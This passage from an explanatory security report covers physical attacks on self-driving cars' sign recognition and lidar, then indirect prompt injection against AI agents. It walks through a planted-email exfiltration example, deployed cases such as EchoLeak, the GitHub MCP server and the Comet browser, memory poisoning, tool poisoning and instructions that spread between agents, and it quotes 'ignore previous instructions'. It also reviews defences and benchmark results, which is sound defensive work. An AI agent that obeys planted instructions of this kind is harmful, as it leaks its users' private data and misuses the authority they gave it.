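showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − *f*1)(1 − *f*2) … (1 − *fm*)

A car at 30 mph covers 40 metres in about three seconds. In that time, a camera running at 20 frames a second captures about 60 frames. Consider two hypothetical attacks, one that hides a real sign in 95% of frames and another that makes a false sign appear in only 5%.

| Time needed to memorise a sign | Chances in three seconds | Real sign stays hidden | False sign gets memorised |
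|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one frame) | 60 | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| 0.25 seconds | 12 | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 1 second | 3 | 85.7% | 14.3% |

If a single frame is enough, the attack that works 95% of the time almost always fails and the one that works 5% of the time almost always succeeds. The advantage shrinks as the memorisation time grows. The shortest display Wang and colleagues tried was one second, so the memorisation time for these cars could be anything up to that. In their own estimates, they averaged over memorisation times from 0.05 seconds to one second and over three speeds.

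An attack that works well on average can still fail against a car with a memory if it works poorly at some distances. In new measurements against the model they were designed for, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid the sign in every frame from more than 25 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Their average success over all distances was 56.8%, but their estimated success against a car with a memory was 6.6%. For Zhao and others' hiding attack, the average was 87.1% and the estimate was 45.1%. Their false sign fooled the model in far fewer frames than their hiding attack did, but its estimated success against a car with a memory was 87.6%.

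The formula treats each chance as independent, which is doubtful. The light and the paint stay the same throughout an approach, so stickers that work at one moment will probably work at the next. This would make hiding easier and false signs harder than the formula predicts. The road tests are consistent with this, since every combination either worked on all three runs or failed on all three.

Memory also doesn't explain all the failures. The fourth car forgot the stop sign each time, and all six combinations still failed against it. A likelier reason for this car is that stickers designed for one model often don't work on another. The slow test speed matters too, because a car at 5 mph takes 18 seconds to cover 40 metres, which gives it more time to memorise a sign. If it needs one second to do so and the stickers work in 90% of frames, the formula puts the chance of hiding the sign at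 15%, compared with 73% at 30 mph. The three cars with a memory might have been easier to fool on an ordinary road than they were on the roof.

### Signs that only a car can see

Later attacks have mostly created false signs, which a car's memory helps, rather than hidden real ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make posters that look like graffiti or advertising to people but that a car recognises as a traffic sign. The program repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise a publicly available detector's confidence that it shows the sign, while a second score keeps the picture close to a written description, such as a sign with a ghost painted on it. An attacker could put the result on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

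Older methods adjust individual pixels and tend to exploit quirks of one model. Ma and colleagues tested a false stop sign by Zhao and others on eight detectors. It succeeded in 98.6% of digital scenes against the detector it was designed for, but in at most about 20% against any of the others. Ma and colleagues' own generated pattern averaged 82.7% across the eight. They don't know why generated images work so much better on different detectors.

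They then drove two commercial cars past 60-centimetre posters, ten times for each arrangement. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a children-crossing sign. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of passes. After each pass, they drove away and made sure the car had cleared its memory, so that an earlier success could not inflate the figure.

A car that displays a false sign on its dashboard won't necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where their false stop sign halted the car in all ten runs and the older false signs never did. The simulated car recognised the older signs only at short range, too late to react. In a separate outdoor comparison, the pattern by Zhao and others fooled a detector only from about 15 metres, while Ma and colleagues' pattern worked from as far as 30. Brief recognition therefore has to come early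 enough for the car to react, at least for a sign that the car must obey before reaching it. The road tests covered only two car models and two types of sign. The patterns also wouldn't fool every passer-by. Of 121 people shown pictures, 21% took the patterns for real signs, and only 41% thought that such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

Existing defences did poorly. One filter for suspicious patches cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the car then recognised only 4% of genuine signs. Another kept 97% of genuine signs recognisable, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. Ma and colleagues see more promise in making the model rely on lettering. When they left out the word on a stop sign, people recognised it in 19% of cases and the detector in 82%. If the detector required the word, attackers would have to print it legibly, and people would then notice the false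 sign.

These results apply to cars that read signs by camera alone. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands that offer sign recognition, and no evidence that 12 of them use anything but cameras for it. A robotaxi with a detailed map can also check signs against the map. A stop sign missing from the map should be treated as suspect, though it could also be newly installed.

### From a sensor error to an accident

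Zhang and colleagues, whose review of 121 papers is cited in earlier sections, studied what has to happen for a false reading to cause a collision. For each attack, they drew a graph whose nodes are errors in the sensor, detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and whose links give the conditions under which one error causes the next. Two experts drew each graph independently, then resolved their differences.

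Many attacks fail because the attacker lacks precision, meaning control over the exact error. An attacker may calculate an ideal pattern of laser points but be unable to produce it through rain, at an angle, and on a lidar whose settings they don't know.

Continuity is how consistently the error recurs from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues rate it low for a single frame, medium for several frames with gaps, and high for every frame. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames cannot score above medium. Hiding a pedestrian requires high continuity because tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection. Attacks on prediction also require it. In one study, sustaining a false prediction for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

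Proximity is the distance between the error and the car. A car brakes hard only for something close to its path. But nearby objects are the hardest to fake, because a real one fills much of the camera image and returns a dense cloud of lidar points.

The conditions interact in the attack mentioned earlier, in which a false lidar car makes the victim brake by misleading its prediction software. For example, the false car might appear 25 metres ahead in the next lane and drift sideways by 10 centimetres with each scan, which is one metre per second at ten scans a second. It may flicker, but the tracker bridges the gaps and so raises its continuity from medium to high. The prediction software extends the sideways movement and places the false car in the victim's lane three seconds later, so the planner brakes to avoid a collision even though the false car was never close. Tracking and prediction,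 which make driving smoother, therefore supply the continuity and proximity that the laser could not.

The attack can succeed only if the false lidar points outweigh the camera's image of an empty lane. There is little evidence of how often that would happen, because only four of 59 attacks on detection or localisation had been tested against sensor fusion.

Details of the driving software can also prevent an attack from working. Apollo uses its learned prediction model only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and makes no prediction for objects that hardly move. One published attack placed objects around a parked car so that a victim vehicle would expect the car to pull out. The attack would have failed against Apollo, which would not have predicted any movement for the parked car. A test on a simplified chain of models can therefore overstate the danger.

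It can also miss dangers, because few researchers have looked for attacks that exploit the links between modules. Zhang and colleagues list 12 such attacks and tried three on recorded street scenes. In one, they switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started again, which left the car with no predicted path. In another, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the combined detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They inserted these errors directly into the data, so the tests measure how fragile the later stages are, not whether an attacker could cause the errors on a road. The graphs rest on expert judgement. Of 15 security researchers who checked them, nearly all found them correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty.

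### Lasers at driving speed

Until recently, the difficulty of aiming at a moving vehicle was a good reason to doubt that laser attacks were practical. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the fastest earlier laser test against an approaching vehicle, the vehicle moved at 5 km/h and the attacker stood within 10 metres. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used radio interference instead of light to hide a target from a moving car's lidar, but the car was travelling at less than 10 km/h.

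Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that detects a lidar by its infrared light and automatically keeps a laser pointed at it. The device could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Their attack flooded the sensor with rapid pulses, a method already described, and hid an object from the lidar with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h. A car that needed another half second to react would travel 8 metres further, so it could not stop in time for an obstacle that reappeared at 20 metres.

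Flooding still works against newer lidars that vary the timing of their pulses. Pulse fingerprinting protects better because the lidar accepts only echoes that match its own pattern, which seems to be the interval between two pulses. Random pulses sometimes match that interval, and firing faster produces more matches but overheats the attacker's laser. Sato and colleagues avoided overheating by using knowledge of the lidar's scan to fire only when needed. On three commercial lidars, this removed more than 96% of the points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. A longer fingerprint would be harder to match, but it takes more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range.

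The group also attacked a vehicle controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock-up of a parked car. According to the project page, this removal test ran at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road, so no test combined high speed with automated driving. The group also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. Because the attack targeted the lidar, the test does not show what a car with working cameras would have done.

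### Do the attacks matter on real roads?

These results may mean that ordinary engineering already protects today's vehicles. Carmakers added sign memory, tracking and fingerprinting for other reasons, but each defeats some published attacks. Most attacks have never been tested on a complete vehicle, and when Wang and colleagues tried three of the most promising ones on commercial cars, nearly all the combinations of attack and car failed. This evidence is fairly strong for attacks that hide signs, though it comes from four cars at walking pace.

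These barriers may instead hold only until attackers design for the whole system. The aiming problem looked fundamental at 5 km/h, but one group later solved it for a straight road. Memory counters attacks that hide signs, but it also preserves false signs. Ma and colleagues' posters had a 97% success rate, which can't be compared directly with the 6.7% for hiding attacks because the goals and cars differed. Their success still shows that secret software alone is not much of an obstacle.

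The evidence for the second reading is strongest for false signs, where an attacker needs only a printed poster and the tests used cars that people drive. The likely harm is a wrong speed limit or an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous mainly when someone is following closely. Hiding an obstacle from a car with several sensors would do more damage, but the attacker would need special equipment, the right stretch of road and a way to fool the cameras as well. No test described here combined all of these at normal speed, so the 96% for lidar should not be read as a collision rate.

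Researchers carried out all of these attacks, mostly on closed sites, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries. Putting a traffic cone on the bonnet is an easier way to stop a robotaxi. Malicious use of a poster or a laser would also be hard to distinguish afterwards from an ordinary mistake by the vehicle. An investigator would need the raw sensor data from the seconds before the braking, which would show the poster or the patch of scattered points left by a flood of laser pulses.

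## From 2022: hidden instructions in what software agents read

A sentence on a web page can replace a software agent's whole task, because the language model inside the agent receives instructions and information in the same form. This goes further than a false road sign, which can make a car slow down but doesn't change its destination. People began exploiting this weakness in software agents in 2022, and attackers have since planted instructions in web pages, emails, images, tools and agents' memories.

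### Orders and information in one sequence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces its output one token at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token from everything that came before:

*P*(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

Here *s* stands for the developer's instructions, *u* for the user's request, and *d* for the emails, web pages and tool results the agent has collected. The scaffolding joins all three into one sequence and marks where each part begins. Developers train models to give *s* and *u* priority over *d*, but that priority is only a learned tendency, and no rule in the model's calculation stops a sentence in *d* from changing what the model does next. Developers can't remove *d*, because the agent needs it for tasks such as summarising an email or comparing two prices.

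Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it handles the data, so a name typed into a form cannot become part of the command. Language models have no such step. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to applications that put developers' instructions and strangers' text into a single input. Secret keys can largely fix a similar weakness in cars' CAN bus, but they help less here because an agent has to read text from strangers to do its job.

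Even with a perfect label on every piece of text, an agent would still have to decide which instructions to follow, because that depends on what the user asked for. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. This instruction is just information if the user wants a summary, but it is an order if the user has told the agent to do what the document says. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data could not follow a recipe or a set-up guide. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company can solve once and leave behind.

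### The first demonstrations

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which the language model GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but instead followed an instruction within it to ignore the translation task. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" the same month. Twitter users soon tried it on a bot that promoted remote work, and their replies made the bot post absurd statements. In all these cases, the attacker wrote to the model directly.

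Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in February 2023 that an attacker can manipulate a model without interacting with it directly. They hid instructions in a web page, and when a user opened the page alongside Microsoft's Bing Chat, the chatbot followed them and tried to persuade the user to reveal personal details. In test applications, they also stored an instruction in an assistant's memory that took effect in a later session, and made an email assistant pass an instruction on to other people. Most later attacks on agents build on one of these ideas.

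### From a planted email to an unwanted tool call

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it. An attacker has already sent the user an email with the word "invoice" in its subject line. The visible part is an advertisement. Below it, in white letters on a white background, the attacker asks whoever handles payments to first send the latest bank statement to a "verification" address. The request is worded like an accounting procedure.

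The agent searches the mailbox with the user's access rights and retrieves several emails, including the attacker's. They enter the model's input as plain text, which doesn't show that one paragraph was white. The model then generates its next output from both the user's request and the false procedure. If the model treats the procedure as part of the task, the agent fetches the bank statement with its next tool call and sends it to the attacker with another.

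The scaffolding checks that each call has the right format and that the agent is allowed to use the tool. Both checks succeed, because the user gave the agent access to files and email. The agent then pays the plumber and reports that it is done, so the user has no reason to look further. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

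The attack can fail if the search doesn't return the email, the model ignores the paragraph, or the agent has no tool for sending files. Partial success is therefore much more common than complete success. *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that simple injections partly diverted web agents in up to 86% of scenarios in one benchmark, but the agents completed the attacker's goal far less often.

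### What each channel gives an attacker

An attacker can put instructions on a web page and wait for agents to visit, without knowing anything about the agents' users. A browser doesn't display text that the page's code places off-screen or in a comment, but an agent that reads the code receives it. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 pages in which such hidden instructions changed 15% to 29% of summaries, depending on the model. A server can also recognise an agent by its browser settings or behaviour and send it a different page, so a person who checks the same address finds nothing wrong.

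An attacker can email a chosen person, who doesn't have to go looking for the message. A mailbox also tends to contain private information and provide a way to send it out, and a data thief needs both.

An image can carry an instruction past software that checks only text. The attacker can write faint words in the image or search for small pixel changes, much as researchers did to fool image classifiers. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and others used small changes of this kind to hide instructions in images and sounds. When a user asked a harmless question about the image, the model followed the hidden instruction. Agents that work from screenshots are also vulnerable to fake pop-ups and notifications, which succeeded in up to 93% of attempts in one Android test.

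Tool results arrive in the middle of a task, so an agent can mistake a planted instruction for the next step. An attacker can also split the attack between several results. Chang and colleagues describe such an attack on Devin, a programming agent. One web page made Devin start a server that offered its files and then visit a second page. The second page made it open the server to the internet and reveal the address. A filter that examined each page separately could have missed the danger. In another case, an instruction in a spreadsheet cell made a model write customer data into its answer as a control code. The terminal program on the user's Mac acted on the code and sent the data out. The model did not call a tool to send the data, so a check on tool calls would not have caught the leak.

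Tool descriptions take effect even earlier. Many agents get outside tools from MCP servers, programs that follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The scaffolding typically puts each tool's description into the model's input before the task begins, so a hostile description can influence the agent even if it never uses that tool. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a calculator tool whose description contained instructions to read a private key and include it in the calculator's input. A tool's publisher can also change its description after the user has approved it.

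A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to teach an agent a particular job. An attacker who can put instructions in a skill benefits from the user's trust in it, because the agent is meant to follow what the skill says. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an attacker took a genuine skill about security practices and added instructions in invisible characters. The file looked normal to a human reader, but Anthropic's Claude read the hidden characters and ran the attacker's command.

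### Memory that carries an attack forward

Many assistants store facts about their users between sessions, so an attacker who succeeds once may benefit many times. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two equations:

*M*(*t*) = *U*(*M*(*t*−1), τ(*t*))

*c*(*t*) = ρ(*M*(*t*−1), *x*(*t*))

An agent with long-term memory keeps a record of each session, including web pages and tool results. It extracts new memories from that record and merges them with old ones. When the user starts a new task, the agent selects stored memories to include in the model's input. If an attacker alters one tool result, the agent may copy the false information into memory and retrieve it weeks later, when it looks like something the user once said.

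Chang and colleagues describe such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. The user asked for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot wrote the summary, then followed a planted instruction to ask whether it had been helpful. Either answer from the user caused Copilot to store a malicious rule, which influenced later conversations.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of attack works. It combined documents such as news articles, patients' patents and program code with 700 attacker goals. Of these goals, 500 were to influence the assistant's answers, for instance to favour a brand, and 200 were to influence its actions, for instance to upload files to the attacker's site. The attacker controlled only the document and could not see the model, the memory or later conversations. One language model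 proposed wordings for the attack and another criticised the failures, until they produced a template that worked with many documents and goals.

The group counted an attempt to plant a memory as successful only if the stored memory had the meaning the attacker intended. In separate tests with a new conversation, the group measured how often an assistant that had retrieved a false memory acted on it. The last column below covers tasks related to the memory.

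| Model | Stored a memory aimed at answers | Stored a memory aimed at actions | Acted on a retrieved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude rarely stored false memories meant to influence its actions, but when one was in its input, Claude acted on it in 60% of tests. Keeping false memories out therefore matters more than relying on the model to ignore them later. The design around the model also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it was given the document format and memory tools used for Claude or Gemini.

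The full attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, later retrieves it and uses it. When the aim was to influence the assistant's actions, the full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of tests if the later task was related to the false memory, and in at most 5% if it was not. Another language model judged the results, which adds some uncertainty. The group also tried the attack on the public websites of three assistants and planted the false memory in 22 to 24 of 25 cases on each. These tests used only attacks that had already worked, so they confirm that real products are vulnerable but do not show how often an attack on them would succeed.

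Warnings in the developer's instructions protected some models better than others. With carefully optimised warnings, Kimi stored 6.2% of the memories aimed at answers, but an attacker who adapted to the warnings raised this to 64.6%. With the same warnings, Claude and Gemini stored none under either attack.

### Cases in deployed products

Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. The attacker sent an employee one email, worded as advice to a human reader so that Microsoft's injection filter would let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential text into the address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the text to the attacker through an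 approved Microsoft Teams address. The employee did not have to click on anything. Every email, file or chat that Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that it knew of no affected customers.

In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents work with program code stored on GitHub. The attacker wrote a false problem report in a public project. Chang and colleagues explain that when the owner asked an agent to deal with the report, the agent copied information from the owner's private projects into a proposed change that anyone could read. Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't fix this in the server alone, because the user's access token permitted every step. It recommended allowing an agent only one project per session. GitHub later added an optional mode that hides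 text in public projects from agents if the person who wrote it lacks write access.

Researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, attacked the rival browser Comet, whose built-in agent can visit sites where the user is logged in. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their account with Perplexity, Comet's maker, and read the code in their Gmail. It then posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. Perplexity released two fixes. Brave found the first incomplete and, after publishing its account of the attack in August 2025, reported that the second was incomplete too.

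None of these repairs gave the model a reliable way to tell instructions from information. Microsoft closed one route for leaking data, and GitHub reduced what strangers could add to the model's input. The same problem keeps appearing in new products. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports a flaw in Amazon's programming agent that let project files prepared by an attacker trigger a data leak once the user had opened the project and sent the agent a message.

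### Google DeepMind's six classes of trap

Franklin and colleagues define an agent trap as content built to misdirect or exploit an agent that encounters it. They sort traps by the part of the agent's operation they target, so their categories include attacks that contain no instructions.

| Class | Target | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Text in a page's code that people can't see | Experiments and live web pages |
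| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or falsely authoritative wording | Mostly laboratory studies of bias in models |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False records in a company's document store | Experiments and attacks on real products |
| Behavioural control | Actions | A command to send out private files | Attacks on real products and live web pages |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A false report that makes many trading agents sell at once | Simulations and comparisons with financial markets |
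| Human-in-the-loop | The supervisor | A misleading summary that a person approves | One report of a demonstration, otherwise prediction |

Semantic manipulation is hard to filter because it contains no command to detect. In one experiment, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. The experiment shows a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but not that anyone has done so.

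Matija Franklin, the lead author, wrote on X that documented proofs of concept exist for every type of trap, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. But his paper calls systemic and human-in-the-loop traps more theoretical, and describes one systemic trap, which spreads harmless-looking fragments of an attack among several agents, as more hypothetical than demonstrated. The attack on Devin also used fragments, but against a single agent.

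The clearest evidence of attacks outside experiments is for content injection and behavioural control. Memory attacks have also begun to appear. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were using "summarise with AI" buttons to make assistants remember them as trusted sources. For the other three classes, there are at most proofs of concept.

### Instructions that spread between agents

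An attacker can instruct an agent to copy the injected instruction into whatever it writes next. If another agent reads that message and follows the instruction, the attack spreads without further work by the attacker. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which emails carrying such instructions passed between connected assistants and leaked private data. In another experiment, Gu and others put an adversarial image into the memory of one simulated agent. The agents talked in pairs, and the image spread until almost all of them misbehaved.

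Whether such an attack grows depends on how many new victims each victim produces. Let *n* be the number of other assistants that receive the message from one compromised assistant, and *p* the share of them that obey and pass it on. The average number of new victims is

*R* = *n*·*p*

If *n* is 50 and *p* is 1%, *R* is 0.5, and the attack dies out after reaching about two assistants on average. If *p* is 4%, *R* is 2, and the tenth round alone adds about 1,000 victims. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore stop an outbreak even though some attacks still succeed. Limiting how many messages an agent may send without approval has the same effect because it reduces *n*. The calculation assumes the attacker's wording works equally well everywhere, which is most plausible when many assistants run on the same model.

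Agents can also pass authority to other agents. In some systems, an agent called the orchestrator divides a task among others. Triedman and others found that hostile content could make orchestrators involve agents the user never meant to use, which allowed attackers to run code of their choice. The attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator.

### Injections on the open web

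In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google looked for typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", had its Gemini model judge the context, and checked the results by hand. Most of the phrase matches came from articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, requests to AI summarisers, advertising and attempts to keep agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so this could be a small increase in a small number.

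Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, roughly one per 124,000 addresses. Site operators had placed about 80% of these injections themselves, often to protect their content or identify bots. When examples from two other search services were included, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common was a request for random numbers.

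The group then tested the injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models that had to summarise the pages. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which shows that a sentence is in a comment or a heading, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Developers can therefore gain some protection by not stripping pages down to text. But both this study and Google's searched for known phrases, and would have missed an injection written like ordinary advice, as in EchoLeak.

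Some attackers already use prompt injection to try to get money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten live injections, including one with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tools.

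*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found sites that tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site offered a fake programming library and hid instructions for paying a small "licence fee". SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler tested 26 models in a closed environment and four made the payment. The attacker's account had received some money, but never the amount requested on the site, so there is no sign that a real agent paid.

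### Job applications

Employers often use language models to screen job applications, which gives applicants a reason to hide text in their résumés. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can extract but people can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

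In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was only keywords, such as skills the applicant may not have. Applicants hid keywords to fool keyword searches long before language models read résumés, and the keywords don't instruct the model to do anything. Applying the group's percentages to its two collections gives about 140 résumés with actual instructions, or one in 1,400. Whether hidden keywords alone count as prompt injection depends on the definition, but an employer would want to catch them too.

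The overall rate is also approximate. Manual checks suggested that 86% of the detector's alarms were correct, which would lower the estimate to about 0.9%. The reviewers found nothing hidden in 100 résumés without alarms, but with a sample that small, up to 3% of such résumés could still have hidden content. In the collection that goes back furthest, the flagged share was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The group suspects that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick.

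### Criminal tools and poisoned add-ons

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. Mentions are weak evidence of attacks, and the figure doesn't separate injection from the other two topics. Forum members also discussed a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fake GitHub projects, more than 800 of them disguised as skills or MCP servers.

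Defenders' AI tools have become targets too. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing a prompt injection meant to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of its code. The attackers presumably mentioned nuclear weapons to make the analysing model refuse to continue.

In November 2026, the security company Ox Security published a survey of 542,207 open-source software components from the npm and PyPI software libraries and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description) appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious. Because the 22% covers only flagged servers, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say how many there were, it can't be used to estimate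 how likely a user is to install a poisoned server. Ox also sells security products and used its own definition of suspicious.

Comparisons within the flagged group are more informative. Of the flagged MCP servers, 16% contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component, a traditional sign of malware. None of the flagged skills contained such code, so a scanner that looked only for it would have missed them all, including the 26% that contained injection or poisoning. Ox also reports that 82% of servers were malicious in the first version it saw, which can only mean 82% of flagged servers. A check that compares each new version with the last would have had no clean version of these servers to start from.

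## From 2023: training agents to resist, and attackers who adapt

Most injections on the open web are crude, and a model that reliably ignored instructions in emails and web pages would make these attacks harmless. Since 2023, developers have tried to train models to do this. Every application that uses such a model gets its resistance, so a small firm building an agent is protected without extra work. The agent can also still use the legitimate content around an attack. If an email contains both a plumber's invoice and a hostile paragraph, a resistant agent ignores the paragraph and pays the invoice, while a filter that deletes the email also deletes the invoice.

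*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts indirect injection with a jailbreak, in which the user tries to talk a model into breaking its developer's rules. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but in an indirect injection the user's request is legitimate, so an agent that refuses it has also failed.

### Teaching a model which text to obey

The simplest methods change only the model's input and require no training. Spotlighting puts markers around text from outside and tells the model not to treat anything between them as an instruction. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. But an attacker can imitate the markers, and repeating the request does little against an instruction written to look like part of that request.

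Other methods train the model to resist attacks. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the correct answer always follows the higher-ranked one. StruQ, which Chen and others published in 2024, keeps the request and the data in separate, specially marked fields. It trains the model on examples whose data contains injections, with the answer to the user's request as the correct output.

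The same group's later systems, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, use preference training, which shows the model a bad answer as well as a good one. Let *x* be an input that contains an injection, *y*⁺ an answer that serves the user and *y*⁻ an answer that follows the injection. A common form of preference training minimises

−log σ( β·[ log(π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)) ] )

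Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. The expression falls when the good answer becomes more probable or the hijacked answer becomes less probable.

Detectors check incoming text without changing the agent's model. PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to label text as harmless or hostile. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request.

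False alarms are a serious problem for detectors because real injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on roughly one page per 124,000 addresses searched. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every injection it could catch.

### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers compare these defences mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and others published in 2024. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank, and contains 97 user tasks. Each attack test pairs a user task with an attacker's task and hides the attacker's instruction in a tool result. A program then checks what the agent did.

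This gives three scores: the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate, which here means the share of attacked tests in which the agent completes the attacker's task. The scores need to be read together. An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score for security but zero for usefulness, and one that completes both the user's task and the attacker's still counts as fully useful under attack.

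A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is too weak to do what the attacker wants. In He and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model completed 40% of the user's tasks when there was no attack, and attackers succeeded in 13% of tests. A more capable small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 62%, and attackers succeeded in 33%.

He and colleagues also added published defences to Qwen3-4B and ran five kinds of fixed attack, with 420 tests of each:

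| Defence | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent finished about a quarter fewer of the user's tasks under attack, because the detector discards the whole of any document it flags. All the attacks in this table were written in advance and did not change in response to a defence.

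### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had earlier broken defences for image classifiers in the same way. They objected that designers of language-model defences mostly tested against old lists of attacks, or with general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

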